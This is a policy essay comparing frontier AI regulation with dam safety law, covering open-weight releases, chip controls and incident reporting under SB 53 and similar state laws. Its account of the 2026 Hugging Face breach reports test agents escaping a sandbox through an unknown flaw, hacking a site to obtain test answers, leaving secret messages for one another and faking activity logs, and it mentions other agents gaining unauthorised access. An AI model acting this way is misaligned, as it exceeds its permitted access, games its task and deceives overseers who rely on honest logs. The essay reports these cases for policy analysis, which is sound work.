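The last good time to inspect an open-weight model is therefore just before publication. Dams are likewise inspected before their reservoirs first fill, but a dam's owner can drain the reservoir later, while a developer can't recall published weights. The inspector should also test the model without its safeguards, because users can often remove them with a little more training. The developer shouldn't get credit for those safeguards when it releases the model, even if it could rely on them when hosting the model itself.

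After a developer publishes a model, officials can still order websites to take it down and large computing companies to stop running it. Most businesses would comply, so this could greatly reduce ordinary use, but it would do little about criminals who had kept a copy. If 100,000 people had downloaded the model and 99% deleted it, 1,000 people would still have it. Inspecting a published model is still worthwhile, because a bank or hospital that knows what the model can do has a chance to prepare.

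Weil thinks a court could plausibly hold a developer liable for harm done with its open-weight model, even after someone had modified it. But liability wouldn't cover every risk that publication creates. If a published model helps rivals catch up, the leading companies may rush out their next models with less testing, and someone harmed by one of those models couldn't sue the developer of the published one.

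A stolen model is as hard to recall as a released one, but the developer didn't choose to release it. Inspectors can check the developer's security beforehand, and the Illinois act requires large developers to explain how they protect unreleased models from theft. Liability can support that duty. *Catastrophic Liability* points out that nuclear operators remain liable for harm by third parties if they failed to take adequate security measures, and argues that the same rule should apply to AI companies. The rule from *Rylands v Fletcher* is more lenient, since English courts generally excuse a reservoir's owner if a stranger deliberately let the water out. The nuclear approach suits AI better because the thief will often be beyond the reach of the courts, and the developer is the only party that could have prevented the theft.

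A competitor can also imitate a hosted model without stealing it, by training another model on a large number of its answers, a process called distillation. The copy may have many of the original's abilities but few of its safeguards, so a good inspection report on the original gives little assurance about the copy. If officials shut down the original, the copy keeps running. The most useful precaution is for the developer to watch for customers collecting answers on that scale and cut them off early.

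### Controlling the chips

Governments have tried to control chips instead of models because chips are harder to copy. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule is meant to stop Chinese developers from using chips abroad that they can't import. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), in The Business Times, cites unnamed sources who say the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to these chips abroad.

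Chip controls are much better at slowing training than at stopping the use of a finished model. Suppose a chip performs 10^15 operations per second and a developer keeps it working at 40% of its capacity. With 10,000 such chips, reaching the 10^26 operations that define a frontier model would take

10^26 / (0.4 × 10^15 × 10,000) = 2.5 × 10^7 seconds

or about 290 days. But to run the trillion-parameter model from the earlier example, someone would need only enough chips to hold 1,000 gigabytes. Eight chips with 141 gigabytes of memory each would be enough, and fewer if the user compressed the model. Officials can find a data centre with 10,000 chips about as easily as a dam. They have little hope of finding every set of eight.

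China has proposed controls on the models themselves. A draft published on 16 October 2026 covers 23 AI technologies and would restrict companies from deploying certain models overseas, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). It doesn't cover foreigners who use a model through a website or an app. It also exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, and would simplify licensing for exports of open-source technology. Exempting public technology is sensible, since the government could hardly recall a model that people around the world have already downloaded. But it also means the draft would have the most effect on models that their developers were already keeping private.

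Both governments wrote these rules mainly to control who gets the technology, and neither rule requires anyone to check whether a model is safe. The same chips could also help inspectors check safety. If large data centres had to report any customer whose training run was approaching 10^26 operations, inspectors could examine the model while it was still in one place.

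## Whether AI regulation can wait for failures

A law passed after a disaster can't retrieve a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. This is awkward for premise 4, that AI regulation can follow the same order as dam law, with failure first and law second. Dam regulators have often learned from failures, but it helped that several things were true of dams:

1. Society survived the failure.
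2. Investigators could find the cause.
3. They published their findings.
4. Similar dams were still in use, and owners could repair them.
5. The law could change faster than the technology.

### Learning from a failed dam and a failed model

The Johnstown flood killed 2,209 people, but Pennsylvania could still have passed a dam law the next year. Legislators would be just as able to respond after most AI failures, even some deadly enough to count as a catastrophe under California's SB 53. But the disasters that supporters of these laws worry about most, such as a devastating pandemic started with a model's help or an AI system permanently escaping human control, might leave no government able to pass a law afterward.

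Investigators of a dam failure can draw on wreckage, construction records and well-understood physics. They can still be wrong, as they may have been about the geology at St. Francis. But regulators can learn from a failure without a complete technical explanation, which is encouraging for AI regulation because researchers often can't explain why a model did what it did.

The breach at Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how much investigators can find out. OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of agents built on two models, one of them unreleased. It had turned off the filters that normally block such work and confined the agents to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment without internet access. According to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), the agents used a previously unknown software flaw to get online, then hacked Hugging Face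 to get the answers to the test.

The San Francisco news site Mission Local reports that a METR investigation found the agents had left secret messages for each other on a message board. About 1,200 agents found the board, and 700 joined the attack. They also faked parts of their activity logs. Detailed logs should make an AI failure easier to reconstruct than a dam failure, but investigators need copies that the AI system can't alter.

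Public reports on dam failures often criticise the people in charge, as when the team that FERC hired after Edenville criticised FERC. OpenAI gave the research groups METR and Redwood Research a narrower task. They could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed, or how well it had responded. Under similar terms, investigators at Oroville could have described the hole in the spillway but could not have explained why eight inspection reports had missed the danger.

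A dam can stand for a century, so a lesson from one failure stays useful for a long time. Twelve years after the Lower San Fernando collapse, California was still using what engineers had learned from it to check other old dams. A developer may retire a frontier model before investigators finish their report, which makes any lesson specific to that model nearly useless. Lessons about the developer last longer. For example, a sandbox that failed to contain one model probably won't contain a more capable one. A developer can also correct every hosted copy of a model at once, while each dam needs its own repair.

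### Seventeen months of AI progress

California's new dam law took effect 17 months after the St. Francis Dam failed. Dams hardly changed in that time, so the law applied to the kind of dam legislators had in mind. AI changes much faster, and METR tracks one aspect of this change with its time horizon measure.

METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then has an AI agent try the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time a person needs. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon refers to the time a person needs, not to how long the agent works alone. The agent usually finishes such tasks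 several times faster than a person.

The time horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months, according to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. A delay as long as California's would therefore span

17 / 3.6 ≈ 4.7 doublings

which multiplies the horizon by 2^4.7, or about 26. If the best models had a one-hour horizon when a failure happened, their successors would have a 26-hour horizon when the law took effect. Growth on this scale has already occurred. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks. Even the five months that Congress took to act after Buffalo Creek would cover 1.4 doublings.

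This comparison is only about speed and doesn't forecast harm. A model with 26 times the time horizon isn't 26 times as dangerous, and it may have better safeguards. Equal multiples of the time horizon also aren't equal steps in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that the tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than the one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. METR's tasks are also tidier than most real work, and agents do worse on messier tasks. Still, a law written around the model that failed would probably apply first to models that could do much more.

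Legislators can reduce the delay by giving an agency power to update the rules. After the 1971 earthquake, California's engineers could demand new analyses of old dams without waiting for a new statute. Arnold and Llerena recommend a narrow power of this kind for AI incident reporting. But federal politics could slow the states down. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that the US government has opposed state attempts to regulate frontier AI.

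### The case for waiting

Rules written before anyone understands a danger may address the wrong problem and burden useful work. Lindsey's *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* gives the example of Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865. The act limited self-propelled vehicles to 4 miles per hour on open roads and 2 in towns, and required someone to walk at least 60 yards ahead with a red flag. Parliament was thinking of steam engines weighing up to 14 tons, but the same rules later applied to one-ton motor cars. Parliament repealed the flag requirement and raised the speed limit in 1896. Some commentators blame the act for Britain losing its early lead in cars.

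The Locomotive Act of 1865 is a weaker argument for waiting than it seems. Fatal accidents had already happened by then, so Parliament was responding to a known danger. Railway companies and the horse-drawn carriage trade had also lobbied for strict limits on a competitor. Parliament's main mistake was to set rigid rules and keep them for 31 years while the vehicles changed.

California's vetoed bill, SB 1047, had a similar weakness. It covered a model only if training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. Lindsey cites a projection that the cost of 10^26 operations would fall from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million by 2029. Models of that size would then have escaped the law because they were cheaper to train, despite being no safer.

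But waiting for failures doesn't ensure good laws either. Lindsey's history of American steamboats has three disasters, each followed by a law.

| Act | Disaster before it | What the act added | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1838 | *Moselle*, 1838: about 150 dead or missing | Inspection of hulls and boilers | No definition of "safe" |
| 1852 | *Henry Clay*, 1852: at least 70 dead | Boiler tests, approved materials, and licences for pilots and engineers | Local and uneven enforcement |
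| 1871 | *Sultana*, 1865: more than 1,700 dead | A central inspection service and limits on passengers | None that required another major reform |

The 1838 steamboat act was largely ineffective. It required district judges to appoint inspectors but didn't specify what the inspectors should check, so a boat that failed with one inspector could pass with another. Competent, independent inspectors were hard to find because people who understood boilers often had a financial interest in building them. Congress knew of many explosions by then but lacked the technical knowledge to write a standard based on them.

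The 1852 act was far more detailed, and Congress passed it 33 days after the *Henry Clay* disaster. Legislators could hardly have worked out so many technical rules in a month. Much of the content probably came from earlier work, as it did with several dam laws. Even under this act, inspectors failed to stop the *Sultana* from sailing with a badly repaired boiler and far too many passengers.

A scandal can also draw attention to only part of a problem. After Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* exposed conditions in Chicago's meatpacking plants, Congress passed two laws in 1906. One of them, the Pure Food and Drug Act, required manufacturers to label ingredients truthfully but not to show that a medicine was safe. The Supreme Court later held that the act didn't prohibit false claims about what a medicine could cure.

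Lindsey concludes that early regulators need technical expertise, central oversight and rules they can revise. That seems right, but none of it requires waiting for a disaster. An agency can hire experts and study minor incidents before anyone dies.

### The case for acting first

In *Trust but Verify*, Singer and colleagues describe the choice of when to regulate AI as an evidence dilemma. If governments act too soon, they may entrench rules that don't work, and if they wait for better evidence, they may leave people exposed to serious harm. They propose starting with laws that produce evidence. SB 53 lets companies design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose what they do, so that officials can check their claims and write better rules later.

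The argument for acting before a disaster depends on how likely it is that society couldn't recover from one. California built its dam programme on the lessons of four incidents, from the floods of 1916 to Lower San Fernando. Suppose that AI regulators also needed four serious failures, and that each had a 5% chance of being irreversible. The chance of getting through all four would be

0.95^4 ≈ 0.81

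which leaves a 19% chance of an irreversible disaster before the regulators had finished learning. If the chance for each failure were 0.1%, the total would be only about 0.4%. For dams it was practically zero. Much of the disagreement about waiting is a disagreement about this number, and nobody can yet measure it.

Waiting for failures also risks harm that can't be reversed, such as a pandemic. Legislators can repeal a bad rule, although this may take decades, as it did with the Locomotive Act. This difference favours acting early where a rule is easy to change and puts little burden on developers, such as a duty to keep logs or report incidents. It is a weaker argument for banning the training of large models, because a ban could delay valuable medical or scientific work for years.

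Premise 4 is therefore reasonable for small, well-reported failures but reckless for those that society might not survive. Governments can't know which kind will come first, but they can try to learn as much as possible from incidents that do little harm.

### Reporting near misses

Dam engineers have learned a lot from near misses. No water escaped at Lower San Fernando, and Oroville Dam held, yet both incidents changed how officials check dams. England's Environment Agency publishes lessons from reservoir incidents, including those in which the reservoir didn't fail. But officials have to hear about a near miss before they can learn from it. Pennsylvania learned nothing from the first slide at Austin because the state didn't know the dam existed.

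SB 53 is meant to prevent this with AI by requiring frontier developers to report critical safety incidents. A developer has 15 days to tell California's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours.

As Arnold and Llerena point out, California, New York and Illinois all define a critical safety incident in the same way. Most of the definition requires actual harm. It covers theft of a model or loss of control over one if somebody is hurt, and any harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The only near miss it covers is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

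The Hugging Face breach probably does not meet that test. In July, Arnold and Llerena thought that the agents might have used every available means to solve their task, without deceiving anyone. METR later found that the agents had faked some of their logs, which makes deception easier to argue. The test also requires a higher risk of catastrophe, which is harder to show because nobody was injured and the financial damage was limited. On 10 August a state emergency official, Jonathan Snow, told legislators that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report.

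A report wouldn't have told the state much anyway. The text of SB 53 on the legal site Counsel Stack requires the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short and plain description, and whether the developer was using the model internally. A one-paragraph report on Oroville could give that much detail without explaining why the spillway broke.

California also requires large developers to submit summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Developers can submit these confidentially through Cal OES's California Cybersecurity Integration Center. Regulators could learn more from these summaries than from incident reports, because a developer's most capable models are often unreleased. But the developer decides how rigorous its assessments are. Arnold and Llerena warn that a company that has to report only what its assessments find has a reason to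 assess less.

No official seems to have announced a critical safety incident report in any of the three states. Confidential reports may exist, and SB 53 requires California to publish anonymised information about them every year from January 2027. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

The public has learned about such incidents mostly from companies and journalists. Hugging Face disclosed its breach on 16 July, and OpenAI took responsibility five days later. Anthropic and Meta then disclosed that their own systems had gained unauthorised access to other organisations. Reuters also linked OpenAI to a May incident in which agents hijacked a German website. According to Mission Local, SB 53 didn't cover these incidents either.

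Arnold and Llerena would require a report whenever an incident was unexpected, revealed an advanced ability in a dangerous field, or exposed a failure of safety or security. Wei and Heim, who study how to design AI incident reporting, also include events that could have caused harm but didn't. California's emergency office told Mission Local that SB 53 isn't meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. That limit is fair, since too many trivial reports could hide the important ones. But a four-item notice takes a company very little work, and officials could demand details only when something looked serious. They would need the legal power to demand them and staff who could understand the answers.

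Supporters of lighter regulation also have reason to want better reporting of failures. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandatory transparency as the right first step when a technology changes too fast for detailed rules. That position is hard to defend if companies can leave their most informative failures out of their reports.

### What prompted the AI laws

No AI disaster preceded the laws of 2025. In 2024 eight members of Congress from California told Governor Newsom that the concerns behind SB 1047 were hypothetical, and he vetoed the bill that September. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) then proposed trusting developers but verifying their claims, drawing on research, history and simulations. SB 53 followed within months. Carnegie Endowment (2025) attributes the shift in state bills from liability towards transparency partly to the controversy over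 SB 1047. The defeat of SB 1047 therefore shaped SB 53 more than any failure of an AI system did.

The Illinois law followed the California and New York laws rather than responding to a failure, although the governor signed it in July 2026, the month the Hugging Face breach became public. KPMG (2026) describes it as based on those two laws, and it keeps their definition of a critical safety incident. That definition probably leaves out the breach, so a legislature responding to the breach would have had good reason to change it.

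The breach has had more influence since then. Fortune (2026) reported that, before the breach, some security experts had predicted that legislators would act only after a "Three Mile Island for AI", a reference to the American nuclear accident of 1979. Within weeks of the breach, California's attorney general opened an investigation and members of the House proposed their shutdown bill.

According to Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026), OpenAI asked California in August to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed. Large meatpackers had also resisted federal inspection, but after *The Jungle* they came to see it as a way to win back customers. They supported the inspection law once taxpayers had agreed to pay for inspections, and smaller competitors found it harder to comply. OpenAI may well want better rules, but legislators should check whether its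 proposals would favor it over its rivals.

California's two September laws on AI auditors are poor evidence of the breach's effect because legislators had introduced both bills in 2025. The Assure Act of December 2026 is better evidence, since it would cover model development and the breach happened during an internal test. But some of its ideas are older than the breach, as SB 1047 would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut models down.

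State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, believes that SB 1047 would have covered the breach. He had an interest in saying so, both as the bill's author and because he was then running for Congress. An outside auditor might have asked about the irregular activity that OpenAI detected in May, but might also have checked only whether the company had followed its own procedures. The breach at least taught legislators a lesson without doing much harm, though the Assure Act is still only a bill.
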